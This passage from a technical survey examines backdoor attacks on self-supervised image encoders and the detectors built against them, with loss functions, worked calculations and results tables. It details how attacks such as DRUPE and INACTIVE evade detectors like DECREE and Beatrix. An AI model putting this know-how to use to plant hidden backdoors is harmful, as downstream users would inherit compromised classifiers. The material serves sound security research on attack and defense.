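With a ResNet-50 and RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, the success rate was 99.51% after the poisoning stage, 0.01% after hiding and 87.05% after the user's fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also found that the backdoor survived better when the model had learned the real task well during poisoning. The attack in BadEncoder was also stronger when the model was more accurate.

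They also tested DINOv2, for which there is no comparable evidence on data poisoning. After fine-tuning, the flip rate was 40.47% on tissue images and 39.74% on aerial photographs, so this widely used family of encoders can be attacked through its weights. The reliance on labels limits the attack, though. When the attacker prepared the backdoor with SVHN, the flip rate was 45.22% if the user also fine-tuned on SVHN, but only 0.04% if the user fine-tuned on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with the same ten classes.

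## Hiding triggered images among clean ones in feature space

BadEncoder pulls the feature vectors of all triggered images towards the vector of one reference image. As a result, triggered images lie far from clean images in feature space and close to each other, and a defender can look for both signs. Tao, Wang and colleagues measured these signs and then built DRUPE, an attack that hides them, in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024).

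For the first sign, they used the Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of vectors. On an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, the distance between triggered and clean images was 0.1073, while the distance between two random samples of clean images was 0.0075. For the second sign, they averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of images. The average was 0.99 among triggered images and 0.27 among clean ones.

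The high similarity follows from the attack's loss, since images that all match one reference also match each other. The distance is harder to explain because the reference image is clean. One likely reason is that Jia and colleagues used cosine similarity, which doesn't limit a vector's length. Tao and colleagues found that a few of the 512 numbers in a triggered image's vector exceeded 1.0, while nearly all the numbers for clean images were smaller. The choice of clean images probably matters too, since they came from the encoder's pre-training data and the reference image may show something different, such as a traffic sign.

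### Beatrix: flagging unusual inputs

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, designed a detector that checks each input while the model is in use. They built it for classifiers trained with labels. It looks at the activations in one layer, arranged as a table v with one row per channel (a channel is one of the layer's feature detectors), and computes

$$G^{p}=\big(v^{p}\,(v^{p})^{\top}\big)^{1/p}$$

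For p = 1 this is the Gram matrix, whose entries show how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places. Higher values of p give more weight to the strongest activations. The defender then

1. computes these entries for about 30 clean images per class,
2. finds each entry's median and its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median,
3. treats anything within ten MADs of the median as normal,
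4. averages how far a new image's entries fall outside their normal ranges, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an entry has a median of 0.5 and a MAD of 0.02, so its normal range is 0.3 to 0.7. A value of 1.4 exceeds the upper limit by 0.7, and Beatrix divides this by the limit to get a deviation of 1. The defender uses clean images to set the threshold, for example at a level that 95% of them stay below.

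The original Beatrix compares an image with clean images of the model's predicted class. An encoder doesn't predict a class, so Tao and colleagues applied the test to feature vectors. Against BadEncoder on an encoder trained on CIFAR10, the test flagged 987 of 1,000 triggered images and 48 of 1,000 clean ones. Against the false-caption attack of Carlini and Terzis, it flagged 856 of 1,000 triggered images.

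### DECREE: searching for a trigger

Beatrix can flag an attack only after someone submits a triggered image. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, which checks the encoder in advance by searching for a small patch that gives many different images nearly the same feature vector.

Let t be a pattern and m a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The altered image is

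$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. DECREE looks for the smallest mask that satisfies a condition on similarity:

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x'_p),f'(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and N is the number of images in a batch. (The paper's formula defines m as the share of the pixel that remains, but minimising that would make the trigger larger.) Feng and colleagues divide the result by the largest possible sum for an image and call the encoder backdoored if the ratio is below 0.1.

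BadEncoder's 10 × 10 pixel white square would score 0.098 on a 32 × 32 image, just under the threshold. The search usually finds a smaller trigger, and the average score for this square was 0.037, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the encoder having learned only part of it. Adding the square to random CIFAR10 images raised their average similarity from 0.24 to 0.99 with a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 with a clean one.

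Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, including versions of CLIP. It caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Accuracy was 99.1% for backdoors aimed at traffic signs, 97.7% for house numbers and 99.1% for STL10. All three misses were CLIP encoders backdoored with false captions about the digit one, possibly because varied captions give triggered images less of a common target. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, and the search also worked with images from outside the pre-training data.

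The high accuracy partly reflects the choice of encoders. For backdoors that used a reference image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. In separate tests, DECREE detected CorruptEncoder with a score of about 0.08 but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which both scored around 0.23. Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to SSL-Backdoor's low success rate and to CTRL's trigger, which covers the whole image instead of a patch.

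DECREE can therefore fail even when triggered images are close together, because it has to find the trigger first. BadVision, the attack on chatbots' image encoders, moves all triggered images towards one fixed target, so they should be very similar. Yet Liu and Zhang measured DECREE scores for BadVision of 0.220 on CLIP and 0.498 on EVA, close to those of clean encoders, whereas BadEncoder scored below 0.1 on both. BadVision's faint trigger covers the whole image, so a search for a small patch is unlikely to find it.

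### Why one reference image is not enough

Feng and colleagues tried to evade their own detector, DECREE, by adding a term to BadEncoder's loss that pushes triggered images apart. When the term had a weight of 0.5, the encoder scored 0.084 and DECREE still caught it. A weight of 1 raised the score to 0.140, enough to evade detection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. With a weight of 2, the success rate fell to 31.0%. They concluded that an attacker would struggle to get both stealth and a high success rate.

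A short calculation shows why the two goals conflict when there is only one reference. Scale the triggered images' vectors v₁, …, v_N and the reference vector u to length 1, and let c be the average similarity between the triggered images and the reference. Then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}v_i\cdot v_j=\lVert\bar v\rVert^2\ \ge\ (\bar v\cdot u)^2=c^2$$

where v̄ is the average of the triggered vectors. If they have an average similarity of 0.95 to the reference, their average similarity to each other is at least 0.90. An attacker who wants to bring the second figure down to 0.39 has to accept a similarity of at most 0.62 to any single reference vector. Using several references that point in different directions avoids this limit, because each triggered image then has to match only one of them.

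### How DRUPE hides both signs

DRUPE starts from a clean encoder, a shadow dataset and a few reference images, usually three. The attacker makes 50 altered copies of each reference image by random cropping and colour changes. These copies approximate the region of feature space that the target class occupies, which the attacker cannot observe. Tao and colleagues considered generating new pictures with an image model instead, but a suitable model may not exist for some classes, such as a type of medical scan.

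The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder to minimise

$$L=\beta\,\frac{d}{\sigma}-S_{\text{near}}-S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{keep}}+S_{\text{refs}}+\alpha S_{\text{trig}}$$

where each S is an average cosine similarity and α and β are weights that change during training. S_near compares each triggered image with its nearest reference copy. S_clean and S_keep compare the new and original vectors of clean images and of reference copies, much like two of the terms in BadEncoder. S_refs measures how similar copies of different reference images are to each other, and S_trig does the same for triggered images. Lowering these last two spreads the images out.

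Matching each triggered image to its nearest reference copy keeps the changes to the encoder small. Moving every image to the same distant point would take larger changes, which could slow the attack and damage the encoder's normal function.

The first term deals with the other sign. The symbol d stands for the sliced Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean vectors. An ordinary Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of points has to move to become the other, under the cheapest possible matching, and it is hard to compute for vectors of 512 numbers. The sliced version projects both sets onto a random direction, which turns every vector into a single number. In one dimension, the cheapest matching simply pairs the smallest value with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. For two sets of n vectors and S random directions,

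$$d=\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^{s}_{(i)}-b^{s}_{(i)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where a and b are the projected clean and triggered values, each sorted from smallest to largest.

Suppose that along one direction the clean values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and all four triggered values are 7. The gaps are 6, 5, 4 and 3, which gives a distance of 4.64. Moving the triggered values to 2.5, the middle of the clean ones, reduces the distance to 1.12. The distance is not zero because the clean values are spread out, while the triggered values are all the same.

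The encoder can also reduce the distance without hiding the triggered images. If it shrinks every value to a tenth, the distance drops from 4.64 to 0.46, but the triggered images stand out as much as before. When Tao and colleagues minimised the distance alone, the clean images moved closer together and the triggered ones remained outliers. They therefore divide d by σ, the spread of the clean vectors, which they estimate by placing a small bell curve around each vector and adding the curves up. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation gives 4.15 both before and after the shrinking. The division only removes the benefit of shrinking the spread, although they describe it as holding the spread fixed.

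Limiting the length of triggered vectors is simpler, but it did not bring them close enough to clean ones. With traffic signs as the downstream task, it reduced the relative distance d/σ from 12.95 to 5.43, while DRUPE reduced it to 0.92.

### Stealth results, and two attacks that hide only one sign

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with BadEncoder and with WB and AdvEmbed, two attacks they adapted from supervised classifiers. WB reduces the Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean features. AdvEmbed trains a second network to distinguish triggered features from clean ones and trains the model so that this network fails.

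| Attack | Attack success rate | Relative distance | Similarity among triggered images | Beatrix accuracy | DECREE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.01% | 12.27 | 0.96 | 96.95% | 100% |
| WB | 95.44% | 2.17 | 0.96 | 53.20% | 100% |
| AdvEmbed | 94.88% | 2.67 | 0.98 | 47.40% | 100% |
| DRUPE | 97.65% | 0.77 | 0.39 | 51.65% | 50% |

The first three columns of figures are averages over nine combinations of pre-training data and downstream task, except for AdvEmbed, which has only one. The Beatrix column is for an encoder trained on CIFAR10. Half of the test cases in each detection column were clean, so 50% is chance level. DECREE flagged none of the ten DRUPE encoders.

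Relative distance fell about sixteenfold from BadEncoder to DRUPE. In the first measurement on BadEncoder, triggered images were about fourteen times as far from clean images as two clean samples were from each other. As a set, DRUPE's triggered images may therefore be about as close to clean images as two clean samples are to each other. This comparison is rough because Tao and colleagues do not give the relative distance between clean samples for these encoders.

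WB and AdvEmbed show that an attacker can hide the distance between triggered and clean images without hiding the similarity among triggered images. Both attacks evade Beatrix, but DECREE detects all of their encoders because the triggered images are still nearly identical in feature space. In a more controlled test, Tao and colleagues kept DRUPE's distance term but replaced its other terms with BadEncoder's. Similarity among triggered images rose back to between 0.98 and 0.99, and DECREE could detect the encoders again. There is less evidence for the reverse case, where triggered images are far from clean ones but spread out. Feng and colleagues' attempt to evade DECREE comes close to this case, but neither group tested Beatrix on it.

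In the AdvEmbed test, Beatrix flagged 52 of 1,000 clean images but none of the 1,000 triggered ones. If the triggered images had been distributed like clean ones, it should have flagged about 50 of them too. They were apparently clustered in the middle of the clean images. A defender with many suspect images might therefore detect the attack by noticing that too few of them are outliers, but Beatrix can't do this because it judges one image at a time.

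Tao and colleagues also modified DECREE to use both signs. The modified version, DECREE-Wass, searches for a small trigger that makes images similar to each other and moves them away from clean ones. It detected all ten BadEncoder encoders and nine of ten for each of WB and the length-limited attack, but none for DRUPE.

DRUPE makes the attack somewhat less reliable. The success rate dropped to 68.23% when all three reference images were atypical of their class, compared with about 96% for random choices. On CLIP with zero-shot classification, the success rate was 91.37%, against 99.53% for BadEncoder, and clean accuracy was about two points lower. Triggered images on CLIP were no more similar to each other than clean ones (0.73 and 0.75), and DECREE missed that encoder too. Most of the experiments used SimCLR and ResNets, which the conference's reviewers already considered dated. In the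 one test with a newer training method and a transformer, the attack success rate was 84.00%.

### Testing the secrecy argument

DRUPE's triggered images still gather around a few reference images. Within one of these groups they may be very similar, and a defender who ran DECREE on images from a single group could then find the trigger. Tao and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to happen by chance. If the triggered copies of clean images fall evenly into k groups and the defender needs m images from the same group, the probability of drawing them at random is about

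$$P\approx\Big(\frac{1}{k}\Big)^{m-1}$$

The first image can belong to any group, and each of the other m − 1 has to belong to the same one. For k = 3 and m = 15, P is about 2 in 10 million.

The estimate is correct if a defender draws images at random and needs all 15 to come from one group. Tao and colleagues' own experiment shows that not all 15 have to. They tested DECREE on ten clean and ten backdoored encoders, using sets in which only some of the images belonged to one group.

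| Share of images from one group | DRUPE encoders caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| 40% | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 of 10 | 60% |
| 80% | 9 of 10 | 95% |

If 80% is also enough in a set of 15, the defender needs only 12 images from one group. With three equal groups, the chance of drawing at least 12 from any one of them is about 1 in 1,200, roughly 4,000 times the original estimate. A defender could run 1,200 scans of 20 seconds each in less than seven hours. Repeated scanning would not be a practical detector by itself, because it would also give more chances for a false alarm on a clean encoder. Tao and colleagues warn that small sets make it easy to find patterns that are not backdoors. With larger sets, a random draw is much less likely to be so uneven.

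Tao and colleagues also tested a defender who knows that the attacker used three references and sorts clean images into three clusters by their feature vectors instead of drawing them at random. Running DECREE on each cluster gave only 60% accuracy. The clusters are little help in detecting a backdoor, since a standard measure of how distinct they are averaged 0.112 on backdoored encoders and 0.108 on clean ones. Replacing cosine similarity in DECREE with straight-line distance gave 50% accuracy.

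These tests all sort the images before the defender knows the trigger, but the relevant positions in feature space are the ones the images take once they carry it. A search could instead alternate between improving a candidate trigger and regrouping the images by their feature vectors with that trigger added. None of the defenders in the paper did this.

The similarity figures give some reason to think it could work. If triggered images formed k tight groups at right angles to each other, their average similarity would be 1/k. DRUPE's figure was 0.49 with two reference images and 0.34 with three, close to 1/2 and 1/3. It stayed at 0.35 with five and ten, perhaps because photographs of one class cannot all be at right angles to each other. Since a few tight groups can also produce a low average, a low average is weaker evidence than it seems that the triggered images cover the whole target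 class.

### Detectors that compare an image with its own features

Later detectors have had more success against DRUPE by checking whether a feature vector fits the image it came from. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to rebuild images from their feature vectors and a few visible patches of the original. The decoder gets about 10% of each image during training and only 1% during testing, so it has to rely on the vector. If a triggered cat has the vector of an airplane, the decoder produces something unlike the cat, and the large error reveals the attack even when the vector is perfectly hidden among those of clean airplanes.

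Against the DRUPE attack, DeDe caught 97.6% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 2.4% of clean ones. Filtering with it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 2.1%. When Hou and colleagues instead trained DeDe's decoder on images from a different dataset, it caught 92.1% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 7.9% of clean ones. DECREE failed against DRUPE.

DeDe did less well in an independent test. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it caught 69.94% of DRUPE's triggered images and flagged 20.94% of clean ones. They used traffic signs, a larger network and a decoder trained on STL10. Their copy of DRUPE also succeeded only 83.05% of the time, and DeDe has nothing to detect in a triggered image that fails to activate the backdoor. Those failures could explain some of the missed images but not the higher rate of false alarms.

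The detector BackdoorIDS covers an image patch by patch in random order and records how its feature vector changes. A clean image's vector drifts gradually, while a triggered image's vector hardly moves until enough of the trigger is covered to stop it working, then jumps. BackdoorIDS flags the image if the recorded vectors form more than one cluster. It never compares one image with another, so spreading triggered images over feature space does not help the attacker.

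BackdoorIDS caught 82.75% of DRUPE's triggered images. About half of those it missed did not activate the backdoor, so the attack success rate after filtering was 7.59%. But BackdoorIDS also flagged 19.18% of clean images. Huang and colleagues counted each false alarm as an error, so clean accuracy fell from 74.99% to 55.95%. If one image in a thousand carried a trigger, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be genuine.

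These methods can detect an attack only once a triggered image arrives. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) improved MMBD, a scanner that can check a finished classifier beforehand. MMBD searches for the input that most strongly favours each class and looks for a class with an unusually large lead over the others. The new version penalises inputs whose features resemble those of ordinary images of that class, so that any remaining lead is more likely to come from a trigger. They report that it detected backdoored classifiers significantly better than MMBD alone. DRUPE could still be hard to detect this way, because it gives triggered images features close to those of ordinary images of the target class, which the new search penalises.

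## Triggers that people cannot see but the encoder can learn

DRUPE hides triggered images among clean ones in feature space, but its trigger is still a visible white square. Attacks on classifiers trained with labels can use subtler triggers. WaNet bends the image slightly, ISSBA adds faint noise that differs from image to image, and other attacks apply Instagram-style colour filters. Such triggers are harder to use on contrastive encoders, because contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore similar changes. The training views of a photo already differ in cropping, colour and blur, so a well-trained encoder may treat a faint tint as another view.

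Papers on these attacks use "stealthy" to mean three different things: people cannot see the trigger, the triggered images do not stand out in feature space, or the backdoor does not reduce accuracy on clean images. An attack can achieve one of these without the others.

### Borrowed triggers mostly fail

Zhang and colleagues, who developed INACTIVE, replaced BadEncoder's white square with subtler triggers and tested each one on six pairs of pre-training and downstream datasets.

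| Trigger | Average success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slight warp) | 10.93% | 5.23% | 17.99% |
| Xpro2 colour filter | 21.46% | 5.91% | 42.40% |
| Kelvin colour filter | 25.90% | 1.16% | 72.95% |
| CTRL (faint ripple) | 29.32% | 3.32% | 97.95% |

On Google's ImageNet encoder, ISSBA averaged 11.03%. Jia and colleagues had measured about 16% on the same three tasks using a white square and a clean copy of that encoder, so ISSBA probably had no effect. Tao and colleagues kept the visible square in DRUPE partly because complex triggers had reached around 10% in earlier tests. Those tests covered a warp and per-image noise on a ten-class task, where chance is 10%.

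There are some exceptions to these averages. On a traffic-sign task, the Kelvin filter succeeded 72.95% of the time on an encoder trained on STL10 and 2.50% of the time on one trained on CIFAR10, so whether a trigger fails depends on the encoder as well as the trigger. *GhostEncoder* (2023) even bases its attack on per-image noise, using a watermarking network to hide information in each picture.

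Zhang and colleagues explain the failures with a short proof. In the proof, a perfectly trained encoder gives the same vector to all copies of an image altered in the ways that training uses. If adding the trigger is one of those alterations, a triggered image gets the same vector as any other altered copy of that image, so the vector doesn't show whether the trigger is present.

This is correct for the encoder before the attacker changes its weights. But BadEncoder's loss has no term that keeps altered copies of an image together, so the proof doesn't rule out that fine-tuning could make the encoder sensitive to a trigger it initially discards. The proof applies better to data poisoning, where the victim's own training keeps teaching the encoder to ignore such changes.

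### CTRL: a ripple across the whole image

CTRL, presented at the ICCV conference in 2023, is a poisoning attack with a trigger designed to survive these alterations. Its inventors describe it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. The attacker alters up to 1% of the unlabelled images, all of them from the target class, and needs no knowledge of the network or the training method. To add the trigger, the attacker

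1. converts the image to a format that separates brightness from colour, and changes only the colour part, where people notice less,
2. applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies,
3. strengthens two of the waves,
4. converts the result back to an ordinary image.

This leaves a faint ripple over the whole picture, so almost any crop contains some of it, whereas a crop is more likely to miss a small patch. When Li and colleagues ran SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR10 with SimCLR, the attack succeeded 33.2% of the time with the patch in random positions but only 10.5%, about chance level, with the patch fixed in a corner. Turning a view grey removes the ripple along with all colour. Each view has a 20% chance of being turned grey, so both views keep their colour in about 64% of pairs.

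The table shows attack success rates with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean encoders | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10–12% | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR100 | 0.5–1.1% | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 1.4–1.6% | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of at least 99%, but this requires a stronger ripple at test time than in the poisoned training images. On CIFAR10 with SimCLR, the rate was 36% when the two ripples were equally strong and 99% when the test ripple was five times as strong. The table uses a test ripple twice as strong as the training one. An attacker can choose the test strength freely, since nobody who inspects the training data will see the test images, but a stronger ripple is easier to notice.

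### Does robustness cause the vulnerability?

Li and colleagues argue that what makes self-supervised encoders robust also exposes them to backdoors. Earlier work had found these encoders harder to fool with small perturbations, plausibly because they learn to give altered copies of an image the same vector. If every copy of a target-class image also contains the trigger, the same training may teach the encoder to associate the trigger with the class.

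To formalise this, they assume that the vector of a triggered image is a mixture,

$$f(x\oplus e)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(e)$$

where α is the weight of the trigger e. Multiplying out the similarity of two views gives one term that compares the image with itself, one that compares the trigger with itself, and a cross term that compares the image with the trigger. Training raises the total, including the cross term. For a triggered image x̃ ⊕ e from another class and a clean image x of the target class, they derive

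$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde x\oplus e)\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε is the most by which two views fall short of a perfect match. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.04 for α = 0.1, 0.55 for α = 0.78 and −0.05 for α = 0.95. The theory thus suggests that a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak.

The proof relies mainly on the mixing assumption. It also treats the vectors as having length 1, but a mixture of two different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. The equation can therefore hold exactly only if the image and the trigger already have the same vector, which is close to the theorem's conclusion.

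The experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues took each triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours in feature space and counted how many belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the ripple in both training and test images, the share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate rose and fell in the same way, but at higher ripple strengths. Against a classifier trained with labels, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. In that classifier, triggered images had the target label but formed a cluster separate from the real members of the class.

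These results support the claim that CTRL works by mixing triggered images with the target class. The link to robustness is more speculative, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Learning to ignore alterations also protects an encoder from triggers that resemble them, as seems to have happened with WaNet. The argument therefore covers only triggers that survive the alterations without resembling them. Training encoders with weaker and stronger alterations and measuring both kinds of robustness would test the link more directly.

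### Why CTRL's success rates vary so much

CTRL does much worse on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR10 in its own paper, and the CorruptEncoder team got only 28.8% with it on a similar set of a hundred classes. But dataset size cannot be the whole explanation. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 35.6% to 46.6% for CTRL on ImageNet-100, higher on average than the original results, but only 23.9% to 34.8% on CIFAR10, less than half the original figures.

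They attribute the difference on CIFAR10 to how the victim trains the encoder. Their encoders reached about 90% clean accuracy, compared with about 80% in the CTRL paper. A real provider would probably use the more accurate recipe, so the lower success rates may be more realistic.

Blurring images during training can also stop the trigger from working. The CTRL experiments cropped, flipped and recoloured images and converted them to grey, but did not blur them. When Sun and colleagues added Gaussian blur to SimSiam training on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.62% to 1.04%, the same as without a backdoor. Blur smooths out fine ripples, so it can remove a trigger that survives cropping. It may not always be enough, because the 28.8% in the CorruptEncoder paper came from MoCo v2, which also blurs its views.

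Strong noise has a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that CTRL still worked when the training images had Gaussian noise of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, but noise of 25 levels cut its success rate to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

### Letting a simulated victim choose the trigger

Sun and colleagues' own attack, BLTO, optimises the trigger instead of fixing it in advance. They think fixed triggers fail partly because contrastive training also pushes different images apart in feature space. If hundreds of images share one pattern, an encoder can separate them more easily by ignoring it.

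BLTO trains a network g that adds the trigger to an image. With x_r for a reference image and t₁ and t₂ for random alterations, the attacker solves

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g(x))),\,f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_g}\big[L_{CL}(x;\theta)\big]$$

The right-hand part is a simulated victim, an encoder with weights θ trained to minimise the contrastive loss L_CL on D_g, the data poisoned with the current trigger. The left-hand part improves the trigger so that triggered images still match the target class after this training. The attacker alternates between the two and regularly restarts the simulated victim so that the trigger does not depend on one encoder. The trigger may change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

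With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 84.6% to 94.8% of the time on CIFAR10 and 96.5% to 99.8% of the time on ImageNet-100, although the attacker simulated only SimSiam and the victims also used SimCLR and BYOL. The success rate was 99.13% with blur, which the simulation had included. A trigger optimised on a ResNet-34 succeeded 82.66% of the time on a transformer.

The simulation matters most when the trigger is least likely to survive the victim's training. Without it, the success rate on CIFAR10 fell to 71.98% with SimCLR and 17.44% with SimSiam. Chen and colleagues got lower success rates for BLTO when they poisoned half as much of ImageNet-100.

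### INACTIVE: moving away from the ordinary alterations

INACTIVE, presented at CVPR in 2025, is for an attacker who fine-tunes the encoder and knows which alterations its original training used. A network generates a different trigger for each image, and the attacker trains it to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{visible}}+0.1\,L_{\text{separate}}+5\,L_{\text{match}}$$

L_visible penalises differences between the triggered image and the original, using several measures of image quality. L_separate rewards differences in hue, saturation and brightness between the triggered image and a randomly altered copy of the original. L_match pulls the triggered image's vector towards the vector of a reference image. Fine-tuning the encoder still uses BadEncoder's loss.

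Zhang and colleagues credit the separation term, but their tests suggest that matching matters more. With an STL10-trained encoder and CIFAR10 as the task, removing L_separate lowered the success rate from 99.58% to 67.84%. Removing L_match from the trigger's training, while still using it for the encoder, lowered the rate to 10.22%, which is chance level. Evidently the trigger must help move images towards the target as well as differ from ordinary alterations. Testing the trigger on a clean encoder would show how far it moves images by itself.

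The experiments used five datasets (CIFAR10, STL10, GTSRB, SVHN and ImageNet) and six training methods, including SimCLR. INACTIVE averaged 99.09% on the six pairs in the first table and 98.66% on Google's ImageNet encoder. It averaged 99.62% with MoCo, BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV (which groups images into clusters during training), and reached 99.95% on CLIP.

Average clean accuracy on the six pairs barely changed, from 72.96% to 73.10%, because gains on some pairs offset losses on others. Accuracy rose by two to three points on SVHN, where fine-tuning often helps. With the CIFAR10-trained encoder, it fell by 2.1 points on STL10 and 2.7 on GTSRB.

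### What people notice

Zhang and colleagues also compared how visible the triggers are, using three metrics. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the size of the pixel changes, structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS indicate a less visible trigger. The researchers then briefed five people on the triggers and asked them to label 100 ImageNet pictures per method as triggered or clean. Half the pictures were triggered, so guessing would give an error rate of about 50%.

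| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | People's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadEncoder, DRUPE) | 14.1 | 0.836 | 0.0769 | 6.4% |
| WaNet | 14.2 | 0.770 | 0.0743 | not tested |
| BLTO | 29.7 | 0.842 | 0.0094 | 25.0% |
| CTRL | 32.4 | 0.903 | 0.0003 | 29.2% |
| INACTIVE | 35.9 | 0.963 | 0.0090 | 49.5% |

A PSNR of 35.9 corresponds to a typical change of about 4 brightness levels per pixel, and 14.1 to about 50. BLTO's 29.7 corresponds to 8.4, slightly above its own limit of 8, so the copy of BLTO used in this test may have been a little too strong.

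The image measures are an imperfect guide to what people see. WaNet scores about as badly as a white square, probably because bending an image moves its edges and a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts that as a large change. CTRL has the best LPIPS score, yet people identified its pictures correctly about 71% of the time. The human test is more relevant, but it was small and comes from the paper that introduced INACTIVE. According to the same paper, INACTIVE sometimes leaves slight colour changes that people can detect. Someone skimming a large dataset without knowing what to look for would presumably miss all of these triggers more often than the people in the test did.

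### Invisible does not mean hidden in feature space

Several detectors missed INACTIVE. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, but INACTIVE's encoders scored between 0.15 and 0.39. Beatrix flagged none of 500 triggered images in one test and five in another. Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished classifier for an unusually small trigger, and STRIP, which checks whether predictions stay the same when other images are laid over the input, also failed. Adding noise to the colour values during the user's training and testing left the attack's success rates between 91% and 100%.

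Zhang and colleagues attribute some of these results to a smaller gap between triggered and clean images in feature space, but the gap grew in their own measurements. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between clean and triggered images rose from 12.8 after 10 passes of fine-tuning to 19.0 after 100, while the divergence between triggered and reference images fell from 0.50 to 0.002. The triggered images had evidently gathered around the reference, as they do with BadEncoder. DECREE may have missed this attack for the same reason it missed BadVision, whose trigger also covers the whole image.

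CTRL's triggered images are better hidden. SCAn, a detector that looks for two groups of images within one class, caught 28% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean images. When the attacked classifier was trained with labels, SCAn caught 63% of triggered images with the same ripple and 97% with a patch. CTRL's images may blend in because the attack pulls them towards many members of the target class instead of one reference image. BLTO uses hundreds of reference images, and in plots by Sun and colleagues, its triggered images also overlap with the target class.

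| Attack | Invisible to people | Inconspicuous in feature space | Harmless to clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | No | No | On most tasks tested |
| DRUPE | No | Yes, by the measures tested | Losses of up to about 2 points |
| CTRL | Partly | Largely | Losses of up to about 1 point |
| BLTO | Partly | Probably | Losses of up to about 1 point |
| INACTIVE | Yes, in one small test | No, though DECREE and Beatrix miss it | Losses of up to about 3 points |

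## How a downstream classifier inherits the backdoor

An attacker who plants a backdoor in an encoder never touches the user's classifier, so the backdoor can reach it only through the feature vectors. For attacks that use a reference image, such as BadEncoder, the reasoning has three premises:

1. The backdoored encoder gives triggered images nearly the same feature vector as the reference image.
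2. The user's classifier assigns the reference image to the target class.
3. The user leaves the encoder unchanged.

If all three hold, the classifier should also assign triggered images to the target class. Jia and colleagues are right to say only that this is likely, because it depends on how close "nearly the same" is.

### How similar the vectors have to be

For a linear probe, the required similarity follows from a short calculation. The probe gives each class k the score w_k · v + b_k, where v is an image's feature vector, w_k is the weight vector of the class and b_k is a constant called the bias. It predicts the class with the highest score. Let u be the vector of the reference image and v that of a triggered image, both of length 1, with cosine similarity c. The margin m is the target class's lead over the runner-up at the reference image:

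$$m=\min_{k\neq t}\big[(w_t-w_k)\cdot u+b_t-b_k\big]$$

Moving from u to v changes the lead over class k by (w_t − w_k) · (v − u). This change cannot exceed the length of w_t − w_k times the distance between u and v, and two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. The target class is therefore certain to win if

$$m>\sqrt{2-2c}\;\max_{k\neq t}\lVert w_t-w_k\rVert$$

Suppose the largest weight difference is 5 and the margin is 1. At c = 0.99, the vectors are 0.141 apart, so the target class's lead can shrink by at most 0.71 and it still wins. At c = 0.8, they are 0.632 apart, so the lead could shrink by as much as 3.16 and the target class is no longer guaranteed to win. For this probe, the guarantee holds only when c is above 0.98.

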